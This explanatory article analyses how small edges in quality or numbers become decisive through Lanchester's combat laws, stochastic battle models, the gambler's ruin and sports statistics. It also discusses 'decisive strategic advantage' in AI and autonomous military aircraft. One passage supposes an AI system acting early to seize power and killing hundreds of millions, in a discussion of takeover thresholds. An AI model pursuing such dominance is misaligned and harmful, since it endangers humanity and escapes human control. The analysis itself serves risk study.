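# How small capability edges translate into decisive advantage in adversarial contests

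## What an edge is and what makes it decisive

In an adversarial contest, such as a battle, an election or a tennis match, one side can succeed only at the expense of the other. Usually one side is somewhat better, but how much this helps varies enormously, even when the advantage is always 10%. A tennis player who wins eleven points for every ten that the opponent wins will almost never be behind after ten thousand points. An army that fights a long series of duels, killing eleven enemies for every ten men it loses, will usually destroy an army of equal size, but only about 90 of its own 1,000 men will be left. A gun crew that loads 10% faster than its opponents gains nothing while they stay out of range. The results differ because each contest converts ability into outcomes differently. Military analysts began studying this conversion around the First World War, and it now matters for artificial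 intelligence as well.

### Edge, quality and numbers

An edge is one side's modest advantage in ability per unit, per step or per decision. The unit may be a soldier, a ship or a computer program, and the step may be a point in tennis or a trade in a market. When a side has many units, it helps to distinguish their number from their quality, which is how much damage or success one unit achieves in a given time. Military writers often measure results by the exchange ratio, which is one side's losses divided by the other's.

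A side can lead on one of these quantities without leading on the others. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, imagined 500 men with magazine rifles attacking 1,000 men with single-shot breech-loaders. After a while the 500 have lost 100 men and the 1,000 have lost 200, so the exchange ratio favours the smaller force by two to one. Half as many rifles have hit twice as many men, so each magazine rifle does four times the damage of a breech-loader. That is far more than an edge in quality, yet neither side is winning. Each force has lost a fifth of its men, the odds are still two to one, and Lanchester counted the two as equal in strength.

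The rate and accuracy of rifle fire are easy to measure, but Lanchester wrote that training and morale can no more go into an equation than one can judge the quality of wine by its weight. Every calculation of this kind has the same limit, because it can show what follows from a difference in quality but not how large the difference is.

Saturation is the point beyond which more quality adds little or nothing to the outcome, sometimes because conditions in the contest prevent its use. Lanchester's book gives an example, though he reasoned it out in advance and had no battle to confirm it. He argued that an aeroplane attacking infantry from very low altitude is safe from long-range guns because the defenders cannot fire them at it without hitting their own lines. Even a field gun as easy to handle as a sportsman's shotgun could not be fired safely.

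### Three meanings of "decisive"

People call an advantage decisive when it gives a high chance of winning, a lopsided margin, or a result the loser cannot reverse, and they often don't say which they mean. In Lanchester's "easy and decisive victory," 866 men destroy 500 and lose about 160 of their own, so he meant the margin. Writers on AI generally mean a result the loser cannot reverse.

Tennis shows that an edge can be decisive in one sense but not in another. In *Roger Federer Holds Court at Dartmouth Commencement*, Federer (2024) told graduates that he had won almost 80% of the 1,526 singles matches of his career, but only 54% of the points. He was dominant in matches won, with a margin of eight points in every hundred. (The 54% is an average over weak and strong opponents, so it is not his chance of winning any particular point.) His wins didn't settle anything for good, since the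 players he beat could return the following week. Federer had won Wimbledon five years running when Rafael Nadal beat him in the 2008 final, and he lost the top ranking as well. He then went on competing, as the players he had beaten had done.

Other contests combine the senses differently. Two equally good shots in a pistol duel each have an even chance, but the result is final. In war, a side can win without a favourable margin. Suppose Lanchester's magazine riflemen had numbered 450 instead of 500. By his reckoning, the 1,000 men with breech-loaders would win a fight to the finish, but they would lose about 560 men in destroying the 450.

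### Decisive strategic advantage

In the literature on AI, an edge that is decisive in the irreversible sense is called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals together. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, credits the phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote Bostrom's definition, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination".

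Being the favourite against each rival in turn is much weaker than dominating all of them, as that definition requires. A tennis player with an 80% chance in every match will win the seven matches needed for a Wimbledon title only about one time in five. The rivals of a state or a company can also join forces, unlike a tennis player's opponents.

An AI system needs less of an advantage to do damage than to take over. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, therefore proposed a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI system that acted too early, killed hundreds of millions of people and then failed to take over would have had a major strategic advantage, but not the larger one needed for takeover.

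Accounts also differ on whether the holder must be willing to use the lead. Bostrom kept the advantage separate from the will to exercise it. Pimpale counts an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage only if it could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. His closest historical parallel is the early Cold War, when for some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several American hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower recoiled from the idea, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The opportunity ended as the Soviet Union acquired bombers and then missiles.

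Pimpale's version is more useful for predicting what a government will do. Bostrom's is better for judging how large a lead has to be, because under Pimpale's the answer depends on the temperament of whoever is in office. The American lead ended, so under either version it was never decisive in the sense of being irreversible.

The literature disagrees on how small a decisive lead can be. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents think that a slight lead could be decisive. They argue that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the pace of progress depends on how good one's best system is, so whoever is ahead improves faster and the gap can only widen.

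Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead gives anyone control. If AI development passed through numbered levels of capability, a side at level 30 might overwhelm a side at level 15 but still be unable to dominate one at level 29. They add that rivals who fall behind can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. The two camps can agree about what a huge lead would do, but they disagree about whether small leads grow. Settling that requires an account of how advantages turn into results, not just a definition of an edge. The oldest detailed account of this kind is about soldiers in combat.

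### Where the mathematics came from

Lanchester was a pioneer of the British motor industry whose main interest was flight. He published his theory of numerical strength in the journal *Engineering* on 2 October 1914, two months into the First World War, and his book followed in January 1916. Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) describes the book as a very early example of what was later called operational research, and reports that Lanchester has since gained a following in Japan as a guide to business strategy.

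Lanchester began by contrasting old weapons with new ones. A swordsman can parry a blow with his sword or shield, and roughly equal numbers on each side are striking at any moment, however many men a general masses at one spot. A rifleman can't parry a bullet, so he protects himself by shooting the enemy first, and any number of rifles can fire at the same target. Fighting strength therefore follows a linear law with the old weapons, where it equals quality times numbers, and a square law with the new ones, where it equals quality times the square of numbers.

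Osipov (1995) reached the same equations, apparently without knowing of Lanchester's work. A Russian military journal published his articles, *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, between June and October 1915, and the English translation appeared in 1995. Unlike Lanchester, Osipov tested his formulas statistically against the record of past battles. His translators, Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, knew of nothing comparable in the following forty years.

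They also name two American forerunners. Bradley Fiske published the essential ideas in a prize-winning work of 1905, and J. V. Chase had them in a 1902 naval staff paper that stayed secret until 1972. Leo Tolstoy, whom the translators quote, had wished for such a science even earlier. He imagined ten men defeating fifteen while losing four of their own, and concluded that four of the victors were worth fifteen of the vanquished. Tolstoy measured quality by the exchange ratio, which is right for a series of duels but wrong for Lanchester's riflemen, whose exchange ratio was two to one when their quality was four to one.

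Soldiers had doubts about this from the start. Major-General Sir David Henderson, who directed British military aeronautics, praised the square law in his preface to Lanchester's book, but warned that war involves too many conflicting factors and too much chance to be conducted by exact science. Lanchester replied that every staff and every newspaper already counted the troops on each side, and that it was illogical to trust a bare count but reject one that allowed for the weapons. His reply is fair, but it shows only that a weighted count is no more presumptuous than a plain one. We need evidence to tell whether either count predicts who wins, which is why Osipov's tests were such an advance.

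The same arithmetic is relevant to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps, because they have begun to show an edge in the kind of judgement that helps win contests. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* reports an experiment by Aticus Peterson, Felipe Csaszar and Daniel Wilde in which leading AI models were significantly better than experienced people at forecasting which new ventures would succeed. This is an edge in individual decisions, and picking a winner is a different task from beating one in the market. Getting from the first to the second is the same step that Lanchester was trying to calculate. That step would matter most for what *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on AI milestones, calls strategically superhuman agents, which are AI agents better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action.

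### What to ask of any contest

The answers to four questions largely predict what a small edge will do. The first is whether the edge applies to every encounter. Federer brought his skill to each point he played, but an army often leaves much of its strength idle. Osipov argued that success goes more often to the side that brings more force into the fight, correcting the common belief that the larger side usually wins. Lanchester's gunners could not fire at the low-flying aeroplane, so their edge applied to no encounter.

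How decisive a small edge is depends partly on the number of encounters. A player who wins 54% of points has only slightly better than an even chance on any one of them, but a match contains enough points for the difference to show. Lanchester noted a similar limit to his own law, which rests on averages and does not hold rigidly once only a few men are left.

Whether an edge is decisive also depends on whether gains carry over. A tennis player who loses a point is as strong as before. But a rifleman who is hit stops shooting, so the side that inflicts the first losses faces less fire and inflicts the next ones more easily. Lanchester saw that this makes an even fight unstable, since any advantage either side secures "will tend to augment". Believers in AI dominance expect an early lead in research to grow in the same way.

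Finally, whether an edge is decisive depends on whether the weaker side can adapt. Early in Federer's career, an opponent at the Italian Open said that Federer would be the favourite for the first two hours, but not after that. Federer saw that the man was right about Federer's stamina and discipline, and started training much harder. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb by building its own, helped by information its spies had leaked. A reader of *Not all capabilities will be created equal* raised the same possibility for AI. The reader expected early strategic agents to have only a limited advantage because the people facing them would be using many other AI tools. If so, the edge to measure is an agent's edge over people with those tools, which may be much smaller than its edge over people without them.

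## Numbers and quality in the Lanchester equations

Lanchester's equations describe two forces wearing each other down until one has nothing left. They include only how many units each side has and how good those units are, leaving out manoeuvre, morale, supply and luck. They are a crude picture of any real battle, but they are useful for working out what a small edge is worth, which depends mostly on who can shoot at whom.

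### Aimed fire and the square law

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the square law in a few lines. A battle begins between R red units and G green ones. Each green unit destroys g reds per minute and each red unit destroys r greens, so g and r measure quality. All the greens together destroy gG reds per minute. If dR/dt stands for the rate at which the number of reds changes, then

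dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

The length of the battle makes no difference to who wins, so MacKay removes time by dividing one equation by the other. Rearranging the result gives rR dR = gG dG, which links each small change in the number of reds to the matching change in the number of greens. Integrating both sides, which adds up these changes over the whole battle, gives

rR² − gG² = constant

Red's fighting strength is rR² and green's is gG². Both fall as the battle goes on, but the difference between them never changes. If red is stronger at the start, it stays stronger, so the reds can't run out first.

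Numbers count twice in this formula because an extra unit both shoots at the enemy and gives the enemy one more target. A better rifle improves only the shooting. Armour that halves the enemy's rate of killing is worth as much as a rifle that doubles one's own, since g and r affect who wins only through their ratio.

Thayer Watkins of San José State University retells Lanchester's example of a machine-gunner who does the work of sixteen riflemen. Under the square law, it takes 250 such gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, because 16 × 250² equals 1,000². Dividing 1,000 by 16 would give only about 63.

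The derivation rests on strong assumptions. Every unit must always have an enemy in view and switch to a new target as soon as the old one falls. Nobody arrives late, waits in reserve or runs away, and quality stays the same as losses mount. MacKay describes such a battle as "a constant bloody mêlée". Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, point out that nothing in the equations ends the battle when one army reaches zero. Anyone using them has to stop the calculation at that point, or the loser ends up with a negative number of soldiers and the winner grows without limit.

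### Duels, unaimed fire and the linear law

Lanchester's swordsmen fight differently. Suppose that k pairs of men are fighting at any moment, and that a fresh man steps forward whenever one falls. The reds then lose gk men per minute and the greens lose rk, however many are waiting behind. Dividing one rate by the other gives an exchange ratio of g to r, which stays the same throughout the battle, and adding up the losses gives

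rR − gG = constant

Under Lanchester's linear law, fighting strength is quality times numbers. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) treats the law as a series of one-on-one duels. The essential assumption is that equal numbers from each side fight at once, so a larger army has more soldiers waiting but no more fighting at any moment.

Unaimed fire leads to the same law by another route. Gunners who know roughly where the enemy is, but can't see individual targets, scatter their shells over the whole area. They hit more when the area is crowded, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

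dR/dt = −gRG and dG/dt = −rRG

The product RG appears in both equations and cancels when one is divided by the other. A larger army fires more shells but also gives the enemy more to hit, so it loses the second of the two benefits that numbers bring under aimed fire. The assumption is that shells fall at random over a fixed area and gunners never learn where they have hit a target, so a larger share of shells lands on empty ground as the targets thin out.

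MacKay shows that a force's strength under unaimed fire is inversely proportional to the area over which its enemy has spread out, so an army that spreads out over twice the area halves the strength of the guns firing at it. He suggests that tank crews fire from scattered, disguised positions, perhaps within the edge of a wood, so that they can aim at an enemy who has to fire blindly. But if the enemy finds them, it may be able to deal with them a few at a time.

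### The numbers exponent

Both laws are special cases of a general form, which MacKay credits to the analyst Jerome Bracken:

dR/dt = −gRᑫGᵖ and dG/dt = −rRᵖGᑫ

Here p sets how much the number of shooters matters, and q sets how much the number of targets matters. Dividing and integrating as before shows that fighting strength is quality times numbers to the power 1 + p − q, the numbers exponent. Aimed fire has p = 1 and q = 0, so the exponent is 2. With unaimed fire both p and q are 1, and in duels both are 0, so the exponent is 1 in each case. (MacKay's text gives 0 for unaimed fire, which is a misprint.) Values in between are possible, for example when only part of a force can get within range, and analysts have tried to estimate them from real battles.

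The exponent determines how much better an outnumbered side must be to draw. A side that faces N times its own numbers needs N raised to that exponent times its opponent's quality. Against twice its numbers, it must be twice as good under the linear law, about 2.8 times as good with an exponent of 1.5, and four times as good under the square law.

An army can also trade numbers for quality by moving people from fighting to support, and the exponent on numbers determines how many it should move. In one of MacKay's examples, the quality of the fighting troops rises with the square root of the number of support troops per fighter. The army is then strongest with a quarter of its people in support under the square law, and with half in support under the linear law, where having fewer fighters weakens it less.

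MacKay also warns against the common mistake of folding quality into the count of units. Suppose an army has 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, and each tank has the firepower of 30 soldiers. The army has the firepower of 1,600 soldiers but presents only 1,020 targets, so its strength under the square law is 1,600 × 1,020, or about 1.63 million. (This assumes that a tank is as easy to destroy as a soldier, which understates the tank's value.) Counting the army as 1,600 units and squaring the total would wrongly give 2.56 million. Under the linear law the mistake would do no harm, because numbers and quality are interchangeable.

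### What a 10% edge buys

If 1,000 greens fight 1,000 reds to the finish and the greens are 10% better, the greens win under either law. About 90 of them (9%) survive under the linear law, and about 300 (30%) under the square law.

Under the square law, the greens begin with a strength of 1.1 million, against 1 million for the reds. When the last red falls, the greens still have the difference of 100,000, which is one-eleventh of their initial strength. Because strength grows with the square of numbers, about three-tenths of their men are left.

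The same calculation for other edges gives these shares of the winning force left at the end:

| Advantage in quality, with equal numbers | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 58% | 33% |
| 100% | 71% | 50% |
| 300% | 87% | 75% |

Under the square law, the share of the better army that survives rises most steeply close to parity. With no edge, both armies dwindle towards nothing and neither wins. An edge of 1% saves a tenth of the better army, while raising the edge from 100% to 300% saves only another sixth. For small edges, the share that survives is roughly the square root of the edge, which is much larger than the edge itself.

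The greens' margin grows during the battle because each extra man the reds lose reduces the fire coming back at the greens. By the time the greens have lost their first 100 men, the reds have lost only about 111. When 500 greens are left, they face 418 reds, and they destroy all of them while losing fewer than 200 more men.

Most of the margin therefore appears late, and an enemy who withdraws early avoids it. If the reds withdraw after losing 200 men, the greens have lost about 180 under either law. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* notes that real battles often stop before losses become very heavy. So even where the square law holds perfectly, a 10% edge produces a lopsided result only against an opponent who can't or won't withdraw.

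Under the square law, an edge in numbers is worth more than the same edge in quality. If 1,100 reds fought 1,000 greens of equal quality, the reds would win with about 460 left. With equal numbers and a 10% edge in quality, they would have about 300 left. If the greens had the 10% edge in quality instead, 49 extra reds would cancel it under the square law, compared with 100 under the linear law.

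### Concentration and division

Under the square law, a side does better when all its units fight together than when they arrive in parts. In MacKay's example, converted here from ratios to whole numbers, 2,000 reds fight 1,000 greens who are three times as good. Red's strength is 2,000², or 4 million, and green's is 3 × 1,000², or 3 million, so the greens lose and 1,000 reds survive.

Now suppose the greens split the reds into two groups of 1,000 and fight them one after the other. Each group has a strength of only 1 million. The greens come out of the first fight with a strength of 2 million, which means 816 men, and out of the second with 1 million, or 577 men. They win with nearly 60% of their force intact, even though each side has the same weapons and total numbers as before.

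Dividing a force into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by N, so two groups of 1,000 have half the strength of one group of 2,000. Division does no harm if both sides divide in the same way and fight two identical battles at once. MacKay concludes that a side with superior numbers should commit its whole force as fast as possible, while a smaller and better force should avoid a general mêlée and pick off its opponents. He cites Hannibal at Cannae, who kept the Romans from using all their men at once.

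Under the linear law, the greens gain nothing by dividing the reds. They have a strength of 3,000 against 2,000, so they win with 333 men left whether the reds stay together or are split in two. A general who relies on dividing the enemy is therefore relying on the square law.

Alliances work like concentration. Cangiotti and colleagues extend the linear law to several armies, each of which divides its fire equally among its enemies. If three armies all fight each other, the one with the greatest strength (quality multiplied by numbers) is the only survivor, however narrow its lead. But if the other two ally, they stop shooting at each other while the leader still has to divide its fire. If the two allies have a strength of 1,000 each, a leader with 1,100 would Outlast both in the three-way fight, but it would need more than 4,000 to defeat the alliance.

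### Cheap aircraft and the Me 262

Cheap drones have revived interest in the square law. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, apply it to AI. They consider four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They recommend that the US military look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them.

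The RAND team's historical example is the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the team rates it roughly nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would cancel that advantage, because three squared is nine. The team thinks nine to one is probably about the largest edge in quality any side can get against a sophisticated opponent.

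The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical modern battle between 300 superb autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper aircraft. Each fighter is nine times as effective as one of its opponents. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheaper aircraft have a strength of 950², or 902,500. The cheaper aircraft win, with about 300 left.

Large air fleets used to be expensive because every aircraft needed a trained pilot, an ejection seat and life support. An autonomous aircraft needs none of these and can be stored for years like a missile. RAND estimated, according to ScienceBlog, that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. Under the square law, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as good (4.7 squared) to be worth its price.

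These results reverse under the linear law. The 300 superb fighters would have a strength of 2,700 against 950, and would destroy every cheap aircraft while losing about 106 fighters. ScienceBlog describes them as killing nine enemies for each loss, which would produce this outcome if it held for the whole battle. Under the square law, a ninefold advantage in quality produces a nine-to-one exchange ratio only when the two sides have equal numbers. At 300 against 950, the ratio starts below three to one and then falls.

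Of the two arguments for cheap aircraft, the one based on price holds over a wider range of numbers exponents. If both sides spend the same amount and the expensive aircraft are nine times as good, the cheap ones win at any exponent above about 1.4. The 950 cheap aircraft in the other scenario win only if the exponent is above 1.9, close to the square law's 2.

The exponent is likely to be below 2, because the square law requires all 950 aircraft to be shooting from the start, and they may get in one another's way. The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* notes that concentration stops helping when additional forces no longer fit. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) gives formulas in which small forces follow the square law and very large ones approach the linear law. Crowding could easily decide RAND's battle. If only 600 of the cheap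 aircraft could fire at once, with the rest replacing losses, the 300 superb fighters would win with about 58 left. The cheap side would need room for about 650 to fire at once in order to win.

MacKay describes a more extreme case, in which a small, technologically superior force fights in a "target-rich environment". Suppose 100 greens face 1,000 reds, and each green is 50 times as good as a red. Under the square law, the reds win with about 700 left. Now suppose the reds are too crowded to use their numbers, so only one red can fire at each green, while the greens find targets everywhere. By the time half the greens have fallen, only about 82 reds remain. Even if every red can fire from then on, the greens win with hardly any further losses. Aimed fire alone therefore does not guarantee the square law, because both sides are aiming in this case too.

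RAND's conclusions about hiding raise another doubt about the square law. The team expects the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, because AI can coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to satellites' blind spots. When forces can't find their targets, combat is closer to the unaimed-fire case, where the exponent on numbers is 1 instead of 2. If the team is right about hiding, its case for numbers is weaker than the square law suggests, at least for aircraft that have to find each other before they can shoot. Decoys are a cheap way to add numbers, though, so some of the money would still go into quantity.

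War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues for mixing cheap massed weapons with stealthy, expensive ones. The equations give little support for this if the expensive aircraft simply have more firepower. With RAND's figures for price and quality, and MacKay's formula for mixed forces, spending a tenth of the budget on the better aircraft raises fighting strength by less than 1%, and spending half lowers it by about 12%. The better argument for the mixture is that the enemy can't aim at aircraft it can't find, so stealth reduces the value of the enemy's numbers, which extra firepower can't do.

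## How luck fades as the number of encounters grows

Under Lanchester's equations, an army that is 1% better than an equally large opponent always wins. Real battles are less predictable, because a few lucky shots in the first minutes can outweigh a 1% edge. The equations also imply that equal armies wipe each other out, whereas in a real fight to the finish one side has survivors. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, sum up the problem as "the winner always wins". They argue that near parity the chance of victory should rise smoothly with a side's strength, not jump from 0 to 100%. How steeply it rises depends mainly on the number of separate encounters in the contest.

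### A battle with chance in it

In *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, Michael Kearney and Richard Martin treat a battle as a sequence of single losses. Each loss falls on one side at random, with a probability that depends on the two sides' firepower at that moment. If G greens of quality g face R reds of quality r under the square law, the next casualty is a red with probability

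gG / (gG + rR)

and otherwise a green. For 1,000 greens with a 10% edge in quality against 1,000 reds, this comes to 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. If the greens start badly and are down to 900 while every red is still standing, it falls to 49.7%, and their edge has gone. Under the linear law, numbers drop out of the formula and the chance stays at 52.4% throughout.

Kearney and Martin give an exact formula for the chance of winning the whole battle, but it takes a lot of computing when armies are large. Their approximation replaces the battle with a race that gives each side exactly the same chance of winning. In the race, each side loses its units one at a time after random waits, regardless of the enemy, and the side that lasts longer wins. While a side has k units left, its average wait for the next loss equals the firepower of those k units, so a stronger side loses units more slowly.

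It is also much easier to analyse. The time a side lasts is the sum of many independent waits, and sums of that kind follow a bell curve. The greens' chance of winning is therefore approximately

Φ(θ), where θ = (T₁ − T₂) / √(V₁ + V₂)

T₁ is the average time the greens last and T₂ is the average time the reds last. V₁ and V₂ are the variances of those times, which measure how far luck can stretch or shorten them. So θ is the greens' average lead divided by the typical size of the luck. The function Φ turns this into a probability, which is 50% when θ is 0, 84% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2. (Economists call a formula that turns two sides' strengths into a chance of winning a contest success function.)

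With N units on each side, the square law gives T₁ = gN²/2 and V₁ = g²N³/3, and the reds' figures are the same with r in place of g. Under the linear law every wait has the same average, so T₁ = gN and V₁ = g²N. A 10% edge in quality then gives the better side these chances:

| Units on each side | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 58% |
| 100 | 72% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 98% |

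The approximation works well even in small fights. When 12 units fight 10 of the same quality under the square law, it gives the larger side a 77% chance of winning, close to the exact figure of 76.8%. It is slightly less accurate when 12 units fight 8 that are twice as good, giving the 12 a 60% chance when the exact figure is 57.5%.

### Why the chance sharpens with the square root of numbers

Under both laws, θ grows with the square root of the number of units. In a series of duels, fighting 100 times as many gives the better side 100 times the average lead. The typical effect of luck grows only tenfold, because good and bad luck partly cancel, so the lead becomes ten times larger relative to luck. Under the square law, both grow faster because each loss also changes the firepower of a larger army, but their ratio grows at the same rate.

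The better side wins slightly less often under the square law than under the linear law, even though its victories are more lopsided. Early losses matter more than late ones under the square law, so a lucky start for the weaker side can compound just as an edge can. A square-law battle is about as predictable as a linear-law battle with three-quarters as many units.

The smaller a side's edge, the larger both forces must be for that side to win reliably. Under the square law, with equal numbers on each side, a side that is 10% better needs about 800 units for a 95% chance of winning, and a side that is 1% better needs about 73,000. With 1,000 units on each side, a side that is 1% better has only a 58% chance of winning.

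Kearney and Martin also work out how often the better side stays ahead from start to finish. To win, the weaker side must first draw level, and from then on each side has an even chance. The weaker side's chance of winning is therefore half the chance that the sides ever draw level. With 100 units a side and a 10% edge, the weaker side wins 28% of the time, so the sides draw level in 56% of battles and the better side leads throughout in the other 44%. If the better side's commander gave up whenever it fell behind, it would lose many battles it would otherwise have won.

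### Lopsided results without an edge

Chance alone can also produce a big margin of victory, but less so in larger battles. When two equal armies fight to the finish under the square law, Kearney and Martin find that the number of survivors grows only as the size of the armies to the power 3/4. On average, about 33 of the winner's men (a third) survive when each side starts with 100, and about 187 (less than a fifth) survive when each starts with 1,000.

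These are large margins for armies of equal quality. Under Lanchester's equations, a side with a 10% edge finishes with about 30 survivors out of 100, so luck alone produces an equally lopsided result in a battle of that size. An observer who saw a third of the winning army survive could not tell whether it was better or lucky. Skill and luck are easier to tell apart with 1,000 a side, because a 10% edge then leaves about 300 survivors.

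Most of this comes from the square law. For an even series of duels, the same approximation gives about 11 survivors out of 100 and 36 out of 1,000, because a side that gets ahead is no more likely to win the next duel.

### Repeated games and the gambler's ruin

A linear-law battle with N men a side is the same as a best-of-(2N − 1) series, in which the first side to win N duels wins. The arithmetic therefore carries over to sport, trading and any other contest made up of similar rounds. A player with a 52% chance in each round has these chances of winning a series:

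| Length of series | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 52% |
| Best of 7 | 54% |
| Best of 101 | 66% |
| Best of 1,001 | 90% |
| Best of 10,001 | over 99.9% |

A player with a 52% chance of winning each independent round needs to play about 1,700 rounds to have a 95% chance of winning most of them. If the chance per round is 51%, the player needs about 6,800, because halving the edge quadruples the number of rounds needed.

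Professional sport shows that a short series can leave much to luck. In *How often does the best team win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) used betting odds to estimate team strength in four North American leagues. For two teams picked at random and playing at a neutral venue, the better one's median chance of winning is 67% in basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. Over a best-of-seven series, that chance rises to 83% in basketball but only 63% in baseball. Lopez and colleagues calculated that baseball playoffs would need series of about 75 games to favour the best teams as reliably as basketball playoffs do.

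Some contests have no fixed length and continue until one side has nothing left. In the problem known as the gambler's ruin, two players stake one counter on each round, and the loser hands it over. Columbia University's *Gambler's Ruin Problem* derives the chance that a player who starts with i of the N counters ends up with all of them:

(1 − (q/p)ⁱ) / (1 − (q/p)ᴺ)

Here p is the player's chance of winning a round and q is the chance of losing it. If the two are equal, the formula becomes i/N.

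If two players start with n counters each, the better player's odds of winning the whole game are their odds of winning one round, raised to the power n. Abraham de Moivre proved this in 1711, and LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin* retells the proof. He gave the counters made-up values so that the better player always stakes a more valuable counter than the opponent, by exactly enough to offset the better player's higher chance of winning. Every round is then fair, and so is the whole game. This means that each player's chance of winning everything, multiplied by the value of the opponent's starting counters, must be the same, which gives the result.

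A player with a 52% chance of winning each round wins 69% of games that start with 10 counters per player, and 98% of those that start with 50. With 100 counters per player, the weaker player wins about one game in 3,000. Such a game lasts about 2,500 rounds on average, and the weaker player would still win a best-of series of that length about one time in 43. This is because a best-of series can end with the scores close, while the game with counters continues until one player is far ahead.

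A small edge is worth most to a side with enough reserves to survive a run of bad luck. If the better player starts with 10 counters and the opponent with 100, the better player's chance drops to 55%. It would be hardly any lower against an opponent with unlimited counters, because the main danger is running out early, before there have been enough rounds for the edge to outweigh luck. With 50 counters, the better player would have a 98% chance of never running out, even against the unlimited opponent.

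### Few encounters, or only one

An exercise in LibreTexts shows how much the number of rounds matters. A gambler starts with $40 at an American roulette table and bets $1 at a time on red, hoping to leave with $50. On a fair wheel, the gambler would succeed 80% of the time. The real wheel has 18 red numbers out of 38, so each bet has a 47.4% chance of winning, and this small disadvantage cuts the chance of success to 35%.

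The gambler can recover most of the lost chance of success by making fewer, larger bets. If the gambler always bets just enough to reach $50, or everything when that is too little to get there in one bet, the chance of success rises to 77% on the same wheel. The game usually ends within two spins, so the casino's edge applies to only a few bets. For the same reason, the weaker side in any contest has reason to stake everything on a few large gambles, which the stronger side has reason to refuse.

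Withdrawal also reduces the number of encounters. In the linear-law battle of 1,000 a side, the better army has a 10% edge and a 98% chance of winning. If either army withdraws once it has lost 300 men, the better army's chance of winning falls to 88%. Early withdrawal therefore makes a lucky win more likely for the weaker army, as well as limiting its losses.

Even after many encounters, the best competitor may not finish first if it has many rivals. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) simulated whole seasons and found that the best baseball team finishes with the best record only 31% of the time, despite playing 162 games. The figure is 45% in basketball, where upsets are rarer. The best team has to finish ahead of every other team, including some that are almost as good, and at least one of them is likely to have a lucky season.

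When a contest has only one encounter, luck can't average out, so a side with a 52% chance of winning the encounter has only a 52% chance of winning the contest. This matters most when the result is irreversible, because the better side can't try again. A war may involve millions of shots and still be close to a single encounter if one piece of luck affects all of them.

### Luck that hits every encounter at once

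All these calculations assume that luck in one encounter is independent of luck in the others. Liang and Zhong list weather, intelligence and errors of judgement among the things that make battles unpredictable, and each can affect a whole army at once. When fog blinds all the gunners together, adding more gunners does not average out its effect.

The same problem arises in voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never communicate can still share the same evidence. If a lying witness misleads one juror, that witness will probably mislead the rest, so expanding the jury from twelve to a million would not make its verdict more reliable.

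Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the resulting limit for groups of AI models that answer true-or-false questions. Their formula applies equally well to duels. Suppose the result of each duel depends on the fighters' quality plus luck, and that a fraction ρ of the variance in luck is common to all the duels. If the better side wins each duel with probability p, its chance of winning most of them can never exceed

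Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ by turning a probability back into a number of standard deviations.

Take the 10% edge again, which gives a 52.4% chance per duel. This is equivalent to a lead of 0.06 standard deviations of luck. If 1% of the variance is shared, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.1, the square root of 0.01. With enough duels the individual luck cancels out, so the better side loses only when the shared luck costs it more than 0.06. That happens on 28% of days, which caps the chance of winning at 72%. The full figures for the linear law are:

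| Units on each side | No shared luck | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 58% | 56% |
| 100 | 75% | 67% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 72% | 57% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 72% | 57% |

If 1% of the luck is shared, a battle of any size is at least as uncertain as one of about 157 independent duels. If 10% is shared, that number falls to about 16.

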